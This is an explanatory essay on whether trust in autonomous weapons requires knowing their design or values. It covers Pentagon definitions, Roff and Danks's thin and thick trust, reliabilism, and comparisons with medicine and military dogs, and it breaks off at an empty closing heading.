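# Trust in autonomous weapons: whether it requires knowledge of their design, and what reliability rules follow

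## What does it mean to trust an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, and some now want many more. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

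The people who launch an autonomous weapon may have no later chance to approve or refuse an attack, so they depend on it to hit the right targets and nothing else. Much of the software that picks out targets now comes from machine learning, and even its makers cannot fully follow how it gets from a camera image to a target. Some writers hold that people can properly trust a weapon only if they understand how it works, or even what values guide it. Others think a good enough record in tests and in use is sufficient. A military that takes the first view has to ask manufacturers for designs and explanations, while one that takes the second mostly has to pay for extensive testing.

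### Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled weapons

The definition above follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as any system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", wording that Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses at length. Israel's Harpy drone arguably fits this definition. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and it can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021). Its crew sets its objective in advance, and its sensors then determine which radar it strikes.

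An AI-enabled weapon uses machine-learned software for a function such as recognising targets, whether or not a human approves each attack. One example is the drones Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. Onboard software corrected their flight after they lost the radio signal and used computer vision to identify and rank targets, but operators still made the final choice of targets. The Pentagon would call such a weapon semi-autonomous rather than autonomous, because it attacks only what an operator has selected. A radar-homing drone, by contrast, can be autonomous without any machine learning. Russia's V2U drone is reportedly both AI-enabled and autonomous. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described it as able to find, select and attack targets by itself, even where jamming has cut the radio link.

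None of these terms has a settled meaning. Gubrud (2015) finds the Pentagon's definition helpful because it avoids arguments about free will and depends only on what the machine does. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition was much stricter, requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any real weapon would qualify, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* reads the British wording as verging on general artificial intelligence. Campaigners use a broader definition: Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) classes a weapon as autonomous if sensor processing, rather than human input, determines the target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that even "AI-enabled" entered Pentagon policy without a definition.

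Part of the trouble is that many existing weapons meet several of the US definitions, depending on the mode in which they run. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system that defends against incoming rockets and mortar shells. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can therefore depend as much on a standing order as on its hardware.

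The running example from here on is a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives onto its target. Its operator marks out a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches it. The munition then searches the area with a camera, and machine-learned software assesses how closely objects in the images match armoured vehicles. When the match is close enough, the munition attacks without further human approval. The operator has chosen a place and a type of target, but no particular vehicle, which makes the weapon autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

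### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on something, despite the possible harm if it fails, because one expects it to do what is needed. In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) find that most definitions of trust include a sense of vulnerability, though they differ in other ways. Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-part relation, in which someone trusts something to do a particular thing. The question "Do you trust the munition?" is therefore incomplete. A gunner might trust it to destroy a tank but not to spare a tractor.

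Reliance is just the act of depending. A crew under attack with one munition left may launch it even though they expect it to miss. They rely on it because they have nothing better, but they do not trust it.

Some philosophers distinguish trust from reliance more sharply. They think trust involves a belief in the other party's goodwill, so that a failure can be a betrayal. Since a munition has no goodwill, they conclude that people can rely on it but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Balis and O'Neill report this objection but settle for a thinner notion of trust, which requires only positive expectations about a machine's behaviour and no belief that it has motives. Military documents use the word in a similar way. Under this notion, we can still ask when it is reasonable to depend on a weapon. It remains open whether such dependence also requires something like knowledge of the weapon's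 values, as does one of the two kinds of trust that Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish.

Trustworthiness belongs to the weapon, while trust belongs to the person. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for a US defence research institute, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
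2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

Tate illustrates the third condition with a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car is untrustworthy even if its software performs exactly as its designers intended.

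Whether people trust a weapon is separate from whether it deserves trust. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how well the weapon performs in the conditions at hand. It is justified if the evidence behind it is good enough given the harm an error would do. A crew whose hunches happened to match a munition's real performance would have calibrated trust without justification. Tate compares machine learning today with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

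To learn what people expect of something they trust, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people understand and use the many words that express trust. According to Wood's summary in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), they found that the words fall into four groups, which stand for being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People tend to judge machines on performance, whereas both kinds usually matter when they judge other people. These findings describe how people think and talk about trust, and do not settle what anyone ought to demand of a weapon.

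A single score for trustworthiness would mislead. Wood imagines a system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them every time, but never takes account of civilians nearby. Its performance score would be perfect. A second system has safeguards that make it hold back when civilian deaths are likely, so it completes fewer strikes. It is less reliable at striking targets, but many people would trust it more. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit would be glad to have.

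"Sincere" is the hardest of the four to apply to a munition. Wood connects it with safeguards that show that the people deploying a system sincerely respect the laws of war. On that reading, moral trust in a weapon is at least partly trust in the people who deploy it.

### Reliability, predictability and robustness

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It describes robustness as the system's ability to maintain performance when conditions change, including to conditions it wasn't intended for. Predictability is how well a particular person can foresee what the system will do in a particular situation, so it varies between people even when the weapon stays the same.

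A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article discusses whether the swarm may still hunt them one by one. If it did, and every drone destroyed a tank, the swarm would be perfectly reliable by that measure, but the commander could not have foreseen where each attack would happen or who would be nearby.

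A weapon can be unreliable but still predictable. If the crew know that a munition's camera fails in fog, they can keep it on the ground until the fog lifts. A weapon that misses one time in ten for no reason anyone can find is harder to work with, even if its overall record looks better, because knowing the miss rate doesn't tell the crew which launch will go wrong.

Tate illustrates robustness with a case from medicine. Some AI systems for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics they raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment. If so, the benefit disappeared because the doctors' behaviour changed, and the software itself need not have been at fault. A weapons range is also a controlled setting, where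 crews know they are being watched and the organisers arrange how the "enemy" behaves.

In November 2026, after a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to prohibit unpredictable ones, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such a ban would have to specify whose predictions count, because the engineer who trained the munition and the corporal who launches it will foresee different things.

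### Why machine-learned software is opaque

In symbolic AI, an older approach, a program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If the program mistakes a lorry for a tank, an engineer can go through the rules, find the faulty one and rewrite it.

Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. To build the munition's recognition software, developers would gather many thousands of pictures and label each one as tank, lorry, tractor or empty field. They would feed the pictures to a neural network, which is in effect a long chain of arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers. At first its outputs are no better than guesses. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure measures how far the outputs are from the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. When the network labels new pictures well enough, the developers stop adjusting the numbers and load them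 onto the weapon.

Nobody has written down what a tank looks like. What the network has learned is spread across all those numbers, and usually no single number stands for a turret or a track. An engineer can print out every number and repeat the arithmetic, and still be unable to explain, in terms another person could check, why the network labelled this picture "tank". The network is opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. This opacity can hide mistakes. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in snow, the network may have learned to respond partly to snow, and a test on similar pictures would not expose the mistake.

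Militaries accept this opacity because learned software does some things better than written rules. Balis and O'Neill note that it copes better with incomplete data and can recognise patterns for which nobody has a clear rule. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. A manufacturer may refuse to reveal a design, and disclosure would solve that, but disclosing a network's numbers leaves the network as opaque as before. Explainable AI, a set of methods that produce human-readable reasons for a system's outputs, is an attempt to get round this opacity.

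Opacity and unpredictability are easily confused. Wood argues that an opaque system always remains partly unpredictable to its users. This seems right, though the unpredictability can be small. He also observes that soldiers trust their comrades even though people are opaque to one another.

### What a person can know, and who does the trusting

Design knowledge includes knowing how the makers specified, built and trained a weapon, and knowing how it works inside. With learned software, the first kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee the second. An inspector could examine every training picture and read the munition's full specification, yet still know very little about how it tells a tank from a tractor. People who demand that soldiers or officials "understand" a weapon often don't specify which kind of knowledge they mean, and only the first is reliably available.

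A weapon's track record is the documented results of its tests and past use. People can examine it without knowing how the weapon is designed. Its value depends on how many trials it includes and how closely they resembled the task at hand. A new weapon's record contains only test results.

Wood gives great weight to familiarity, a user's practical feel for a system gained by working with it. Tank commanders sense that "something is off" in their vehicle before they can name the fault, and a dog's owner often trusts the animal more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave as they do. He concedes that trust based on familiarity may not by itself make anyone good at prediction, which also takes some technical knowledge. The munition destroys itself in use, so its operators can get a feel for it only through simulators, practice launches and other copies.

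People may also trust a weapon on the word of those who built or tested it. Most soldiers rely mainly on such testimony, because they learn about the design and the test results, if at all, through a manual and an instructor. Its value depends on the speaker's knowledge and honesty, and Just Security warns that defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A gesture can also take the place of evidence. Tate gives a civilian example: when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may well have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

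Who needs to trust the weapon depends on the decision. The operator decides whether to launch the munition at a particular time and place. Operators who trust it too much may kill civilians or their own side, and those who trust it too little may not launch a working weapon when their unit is facing tanks. According to Tate, operators need appropriate reliance, which comes from training, familiarisation and a well-designed interface as well as from test data.

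The commander decides whether the unit will use the weapon in an operation, and within what limits. The mission and the troops' lives are at stake, and so is the commander's own position, since a superior or a court may later ask why the order seemed reasonable. Commanders are further from the machine than operators and less able to rely on intuition about it. They need what Tate calls assurance, which is justified confidence strong enough to authorise use in a specified setting. This usually comes from an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

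Civilians in the search area perhaps run the greatest risk, and nobody asks for their trust. This fits poorly with the ordinary idea of trust, in which the person who decides to depend on something is the one who could be hurt. It is also a reason to require evidence in proportion to the harm an error would do to anyone, including people who had no part in the decision.

The approving official decides whether the armed forces may develop or field the weapon. The US directive bans no particular type of weapon, Lawfare explains, but determines which systems must pass an additional formal review. Approving the munition too readily puts the same flaw into every copy, so one mistake about tractors can recur wherever the weapon flies, but waiting for better evidence may keep a sound weapon from troops who need it. Tate expected officials to face this choice for the foreseeable future, because it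 is often easier to build such systems than to establish how far, and in what circumstances, anyone should trust them.

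## Must soldiers understand a weapon's values before they can trust it?

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers cannot trust a truly autonomous weapon on the strength of its reliability alone. They would also have to understand it, rather as they understand one another, and armed forces give them no way of doing so. The argument has five steps:

1. One kind of trust depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable. It suits artifacts of every sort.
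2. A weapon that deserves the name "autonomous" will not be predictable enough for this kind of trust, because the conditions of war are complex and keep changing.
3. Soldiers who depend on such a weapon therefore need the deeper trust that people have in one another, which comes from understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. Armed forces buy weapons, train with them and deploy them in ways that prevent this trust from forming.
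5. As things stand, then, soldiers have no way to develop trust in an autonomous weapon.

In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" trust from a deeper, "thick" kind. Thin trust rests on being able to predict what something will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust rests on knowing why it will act as it does, which can carry over to conditions nobody has met before. A driver can thinly trust a car to start in the morning without knowing how the engine works. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) contrasts this with his trust in his wife, who sometimes surprises him but whose beliefs, values and personality he understands.

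Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a lorry, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will face together. According to Roff and Danks, an autonomous weapon fits neither case, because it may do something new even in a familiar situation, so soldiers can't treat it as ordinary equipment, and it has no human reasons for them to understand.

Roff and Danks have in mind weapons that probably belong to the near future, which would choose and attack targets by themselves, respond when the context changes, and make plans that reach beyond their immediate goal. They distinguish planning autonomy from learning autonomy. A weapon with planning autonomy works out how to reach a goal that someone has set, for example by choosing which route to fly and which tank to attack first. A weapon with learning autonomy changes its behaviour with experience,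 so it may respond differently to the same scene next month. They think human ideas of reasons and desires are especially likely to mislead soldiers about weapons that learn.

The loitering munition learns nothing in the field, because its developers finish training the software before launch, and it needs little planning to search an area that the operator has marked out. A swarm of drones that divided up targets and revised its tactics after each attack would fit the argument much better.

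### Is war too unpredictable for statistics?

People can predict how often a weapon's attacks will succeed even when they can't predict the result of each one. Suppose testers launch 100 munitions in realistic conditions and 95 hit armoured vehicles. A commander can then plan on about 19 successes in 20 without knowing whether the next launch will succeed. Similarly, gunners know roughly how artillery shells scatter, but not where each one will fall. If trust required people to foresee every attack, they could not trust many ordinary weapons.

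But the figure of 95 per cent is only useful if later launches resemble the tests. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says he expects enemies to try very hard to trick weapons, much as someone can use a few pieces of tape to make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to many self-driving cars, without touching their software. He also says that developers are very good at building systems that work in particular contexts, but that these systems may be poor at recognising which context they are in or when it has changed. A munition trained on tanks in open fields might go on attacking in a town, with no sign that its test results no longer applied.

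War can therefore make statistics as well as single predictions less reliable, but how much varies widely with the conditions. Tests may still be a good guide over empty desert in the first week of a campaign, but they may be nearly worthless over farmland after the enemy has had months to study captured munitions. Roff and Danks have a strong case against relying on test results in conditions the tests did not cover, though it is much weaker where a commander can keep the weapon within the tested conditions.

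Part of the disagreement is about the word "autonomous". Danks thinks a highly predictable self-driving car would be automatic rather than autonomous, because an autonomous system makes its own decisions and so can act differently than people expect. He mentions AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go partly through a move no human would have made. In his sense of the word, autonomous weapons are hard to predict almost by definition. The Pentagon's definition is broader and arguably covers even the Harpy, a weapon that hunts for radars.

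Thick trust would not prevent attacks on mistaken targets, either. A comrade with admirable values may still fire at a dummy tank, or at a farmer in bad light. To prevent this, a crew needs to know what the munition's camera can and cannot tell apart. Values start to matter when the weapon has identified everything correctly and there is still a choice to make, for example when a real tank has stopped beside a crowded bus.

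Roff and Danks call it a paradox that more autonomy would lead to less trust. This may be wrong as a prediction about soldiers. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts it with the finding that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems. The claim seems more plausible if it is about justified trust. Overtrust then makes the problem worse, because soldiers might become more confident while having less reason to be.

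Lushenko (2024) ran a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of the technology. He reports in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in working with AI depends on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the oversight of its use. None of these three requires an opinion about what a machine values, though soldiers could be looking for the wrong things.

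### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Thick trust requires that a weapon have something for soldiers to understand, and Danks himself doubts that they would find anything like human values in it. He writes that people can usually tell why someone did something, because we all think in roughly the same way. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child runs after it. A self-driving car may register only an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing. Passengers who had watched it drive safely for months could easily have assumed that it was looking out for children.

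Some philosophers, including Ryan (2020) in *In AI We Trust*, think people can rely on machines but not trust them. Ryan objects to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to build a relationship of trust with AI. He thinks people are too quick to treat AI as human, and that this error is particularly serious for moral activities such as trust. On this view, we can trust only a party that has feelings towards us or is answerable for what it does, and a machine meets neither condition. Chen (2021) distinguishes several kinds of sceptics, including those who accept reliance but not trust, those who object that machines have no intentions, and those who regard technology as value-neutral.

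*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) makes a similar distinction between people, whose morality affects how they act when others trust them, and technology, whose behavior isn't influenced by moral considerations. That is true of the munition itself, which has no values, but its makers might have had moral reasons for programming it to break off attacks near civilians. Their values would then affect which attacks it carried out.

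A machine also can't explain its choices as a person can. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* points out that people's ability to explain hard choices afterwards supports trust. We also expect people to act as they should, not just as we predict. After a bad attack, an inquiry can ask a soldier why they acted as they did and whether they should have. It can examine a munition's recordings, but it can't ask the munition what it was trying to do.

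One can reply that stable dispositions are enough. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as holding fire when people are close to the target. A crew can depend on such a tendency without supposing that the munition cares about anything. CSET's *Trusted Partners* similarly describes trust as essentially confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. The values that matter may also be the crew's own. In a later talk, Danks said that the values of the person doing the trusting play a critical role in trusting AI. The crew would then need to know whether the munition's behaviour serves what they care about.

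The way people ordinarily talk about trust gives the sceptics little support. A survey of research, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), describes a study in which people trusted Facebook more as they would a person, and Microsoft Access, a database program, more as they would a system. *Keep Trusting* also cautions that philosophical analysis may not capture everything about real-world trust. A sceptic can reply that people often speak loosely.

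The dispute makes little difference to the decision to launch. As *Simion and Kelp on Trustworthy AI* observes, someone who thinks trust requires the possibility of betrayal can talk about "reliable" AI instead, and ask when it is rational to rely on it. The crew would need the same evidence either way. The choice of words matters more after a failure, because people who speak of an untrustworthy munition may forget who built and launched it. Hasselbalch and Søe want to shift attention from trust in AI to the trustworthiness of its developers and companies, including their business models, and a sceptic about trust in AI could agree with them.

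### Dispositions, values and design

One attempt to make value-based trust precise shows how much it has to assume. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, start from Roff and Danks's distinction and give trust a score:

$$T = \alpha R + \beta K$$

Here $R$ is trust based on past behaviour, $K$ is trust based on knowledge of the other party, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If there is no past behaviour, $R$ is zero and trust depends entirely on $K$. $K$ is the number of values that the two parties share minus the number of the truster's values that conflict with the other party's. Two shared values and one conflict would give $K = 2 - 1 = 1$.

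Suppose an operator cares about destroying tanks, protecting friendly troops, saving ammunition and sparing civilians. A munition that matched the first three values but had instructions to strike regardless of civilians would score $3 - 1 = 2$, which counts as trust. The basic formula treats every value as equally important, so three military advantages outweigh a disregard for civilian lives. The model also assumes that someone has explicitly programmed the values, but machine-learned software usually has no list of values to compare.

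Knowledge of a weapon's dispositions differs from knowledge of its design and is easier to get. Without seeing the munition's software, testers could fly it past dummies of people placed beside tanks, at different distances and in different light, and record when it breaks off its attack. They might not have been able to predict the results from the design alone. The design is a better guide to dispositions when a programmer has written a rule such as "do not attack outside the marked area", but the munition will stay inside that area only if its navigation works.

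Roff and Danks could object that this is still thin trust, because a list of tendencies describes what the munition does without explaining why, and no list will cover every new situation. This is a fair point, but the explanation could be about how the machine works rather than its values. If engineers discovered that the software responds mainly to the outline of a turret, crews could expect it to attack a cardboard turret and perhaps to miss a tank under a tarpaulin, even if nobody had tested those situations. Soldiers therefore don't need to understand a weapon's values, but outside the tested conditions they are less able to predict its behaviour if nobody can explain it, as is often the case with learned software.

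Danks mentions a more radical solution, in which customers would insist on self-driving cars with human-like psychological features, so that people could understand the cars' actions. He acknowledges that this would be a massive change from how researchers now develop these cars.

### How soldiers could get to know a weapon

Roff and Danks propose three changes and suggest that armed forces may need all of them. A specialised soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as some soldiers do for military animals. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and acquire weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the weapons are and how to use them.

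Wood, who denies that trust requires transparency, has developed the idea of a handler in the most detail. His handlers would join while the developers were still training the software. They would watch it make mistakes, try to trick or break it, and, after a deployment, help technicians find out what had gone wrong. This would teach them about the weapon's dispositions, whether or not it has values.

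The comparison with animals has limits, several of which Wood describes. A dog's mistake is usually due largely to the particular situation, whereas an AI system's mistake may point to a larger fault, which networked systems can spread across many weapons. A software update might also change a munition's tendencies, so its handler would have to get to know it again. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. If thick trust has that effect, armed forces may be better off with less of it.

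The claim that soldiers have no route to trust described military practice in 2018, and some of that practice has since changed. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, links Roff and Danks's concerns to the ministry's 2024 rules on AI, which call for suitably qualified staff and for assessment throughout a system's life. But new rules may achieve little by themselves. Roff told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that people won't use even the best autonomous device as its designers intended if the organisation is not culturally prepared for it and has not trained its operators.

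### Trust as a way to win acceptance

All these proposals treat soldiers' trust as worth achieving, provided the weapon deserves it. Troath (2024), in *Trusting technology to wage war*, looks instead at what armed forces gain by talking about trust. The study covers American, British and Australian defence documents on robotics and AI, mainly those that use the word "trust" prominently. Troath concludes that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt the technology, and draws attention away from whom they will use it against and for what purposes.

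Some military documents openly treat trust as a way to keep new technology moving. A US strategy for responsible AI states that trust "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology", and the British defence ministry's AI strategy aimed to keep ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding development. The Royal Australian Navy promised to "develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if trust were a feature that engineers could install. An Australian guide to ethical military AI even describes a "system that intends to be ethical", which attributes to machines the sort of motives that Ryan says they lack. Similar vocabulary appears outside the military. *Trustworthy AI*, a work on medical AI, attributes the influence of that phrase partly to position papers from technology companies, think tanks and the European Union.

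Ronald Reagan also used the phrase "trust but verify" about nuclear arms control. He explained that he would rather bet on American technology than on Soviet promises, so he was relying on the verification even though the slogan sounded friendly.

Troath acknowledges that the study does not show how this language affects military decisions or how its audiences receive it. Armed forces also have an innocent reason to care about trust, since crews may refuse to launch a weapon they distrust. Under some of the American documents, trust should match a system's capabilities, which would sometimes mean lowering it. But an organisation that wants to field a weapon quickly has a motive to raise trust by any means it can, including publicity, which usually costs less than testing.

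The critique is most convincing when it separates trusting a weapon from approving of its use. A crew could know all of the munition's tendencies and have excellent grounds for expecting it to hit only tanks, but they would still need another reason to think their government should be attacking those tanks.

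## Can a good record justify trust in a weapon whose workings are unknown?

If soldiers can trust a weapon without understanding its values, perhaps they can also trust it without understanding how it works, as long as it has performed well enough in tests and in use. This idea has support from a leading theory of knowledge, from medical practice and from the way soldiers work with dogs. It is convincing for conditions in which people have tested the weapon, but much less convincing as a reason to ignore how the makers built it.

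### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory, now called reliabilism, that a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Eyesight and careful reasoning usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory leaves the required rate of true beliefs vague, somewhere well above 50 per cent but not necessarily 100. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, though one with well-known problems.

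Reliabilists hold that people don't need to know how a process works for it to justify their beliefs. A woman who sees a dog in her garden is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina. Similarly, a neural network that nearly always labels tanks correctly is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

A run of successes is only evidence of reliability. In Goldman's example, an unreliable espresso machine can make a good cup by luck, and it may taste the same as one from a reliable machine, but the reliable machine is more likely to make another good cup tomorrow. Some reliabilists therefore define reliability as a propensity to give true results over a suitable range of cases, whether or not those cases ever occur. A commander needs to know about this propensity because the record doesn't cover the next launch.

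Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He is right, and a reliable process produced the belief, but he doesn't seem justified in holding it. A crew who launched an excellent but untested munition would be in Norman's position. If they were confident that it would work, they would be right only by luck, because they had no evidence that it was reliable.

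Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by keeping mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, based on track records. An armed force does something similar when it approves a weapon because of its test results. The weapon must be reliable, and somebody must also have evidence that it is. A record can provide that evidence even to people who don't know how the weapon works.

### Reliabilism applied to weapons

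Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that reliabilism allows people to test and trust a weapon without fully knowing how it reaches particular decisions. Anyone can check a thermometer's readings without knowing what is inside it. Devitt also thinks that many of a weapon's abilities are skills, more like riding a bicycle than knowing a fact, and people generally assess skills by watching them in use.

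She draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who requires success to come from competence. An archer may hit the target through skill or because a gust of wind pushed the arrow into it. Sosa calls the shot "apt" only if it hits because of the archer's skill. A munition that responded to snow rather than to tanks might hit every tank in a winter trial, but none of those hits would be apt.

Devitt doesn't think a good record is enough for every decision. Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only apt belief, from reflective knowledge, which also needs some understanding of how one formed the belief. Devitt imagines a drone that navigates on its best estimate from uncertain evidence, but she would require reflective knowledge and appropriate human input and control before it targets anyone.

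Devitt's example of high reliability in a narrow domain is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. In automatic mode it checks, among other things, whether an object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. She considers this safe because only man-made offensive weapons could meet the criteria. But people wrote those criteria and can read them, so the Phalanx is an awkward example of trust in an opaque system.

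Automated air defence has also gone badly wrong. *The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019) describes the US Army's use of Patriot missile batteries in automated mode at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. Within two weeks the batteries had shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. They had also targeted an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery's radar with a missile. The incidents stopped after the batteries switched to a mode in which a human operator had to give the order to fire. Clark and McLemore, both US Navy officers, note that this change might not have been possible against a stronger enemy. Use in war adds to a weapon's record, but people may die before the record reveals a fault.

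### Medicine as a precedent

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Defenders of opaque medical software argue that much of medicine would be ruled out if every treatment had to be explained. They also point out that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. These defenders conclude that regulators should treat medical software much like a drug and approve it for the specific tasks it has been shown to perform accurately in tests.

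Durán and Formanek make a related argument about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. *Grounds for trust* (2019) lists four sources of evidence for this:

- Checks that the program carries out its mathematical model correctly and that the results match the world.
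- Tests of whether different models produce the same result.
- The past successes and failures of the methods used.
- The judgement of experts, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

A track record is only one source of justification among several, and it can mislead when researchers apply a successful method in a completely different domain. Researchers who rely on a checking procedure must also have reasons to think the procedure is reliable. Goldman's original theory did not require this.

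*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends this theory to teams of people and AI systems. It holds that a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that other evidence can override. An operator with excellent test results for a munition can still be wrong to launch it after spotting a school bus in the search area.

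Medicine is a better precedent for relying on tests than for allowing autonomy. When software suggests a diagnosis, a doctor can usually question it before anyone acts. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The loitering munition is closer to the autonomous black-box algorithms. An enemy may also study a weapon's test results to find out where it fails, a problem that drugs don't face, although bacteria can evolve resistance to them.

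### Handlers and dogs

Wood imagines an opaque military system that testers have tried in a great many conditions and that has always worked as intended. It would be strange to deny that this system is capable, and the more conditions it handles, the more reason people have to call it reliable. If it also always holds back when a target is unclear or heavy civilian losses are likely, Wood thinks people could reasonably call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine. An opaque system could therefore earn three of the four kinds of trust that Malle and Ullman identified. The fourth is sincerity, which Wood doubts an AI system could have.

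He compares the weapon to human comrades, who are also opaque to one another, but Danks points out that people think alike enough to guess one another's reasons. Dogs are a better comparison because they are less like us, yet armed forces have long depended on them, even though a dog may ignore its orders.

Wood compares autonomous weapons to dogs after considering other comparisons. Some writers liken the weapons to child soldiers, but he thinks this suggests too much unpredictability and raises the separate wrong of sending children to war. Others liken a soldier working with AI to a centaur, half human and half horse. This suits a machine that directly extends a person's will, but not one that carries out a task on its own. A dog is separate from its handler, and its training affects how it does a job as well as whether it can. Told to fetch something, a hunting retriever will bolt after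 it, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Two munitions with the same camera and warhead could differ similarly if their developers trained them differently.

Wood therefore thinks people who work with such systems should see themselves as handlers rather than users. Handlers are responsible for what their weapons do. An officer may order an attack, but the handler must judge whether releasing the weapon at that place and time would be lawful, and must call off the attack if it would not. Wood thinks handlers should treat the weapons as partners because that attitude would make people more careful, though he doesn't claim that the weapons are agents. He also thinks familiarity with a weapon would give handlers a quick check when there is no time to study data or explanations.

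One argument for trust relies on test results, which anyone can inspect, and another on a handler's feel for the machine, which only the handler has access to. Wood eventually gives priority to the handler's feel, and says trust should not be built on academic understandings of how reliable a system is for some task. That goes too far, because hunches improve when people quickly find out whether they were right. A dog handler sees most of the dog's mistakes, but a munition's crew may never learn what it hit. Wood offers no experiment in which handlers predicted a weapon's failures better than people who had only read its test results. Making handlers responsible also does harm if it leads an inquiry to blame a sergeant for a fault in the pictures used to train the weapon.

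### Same weapon, same conditions

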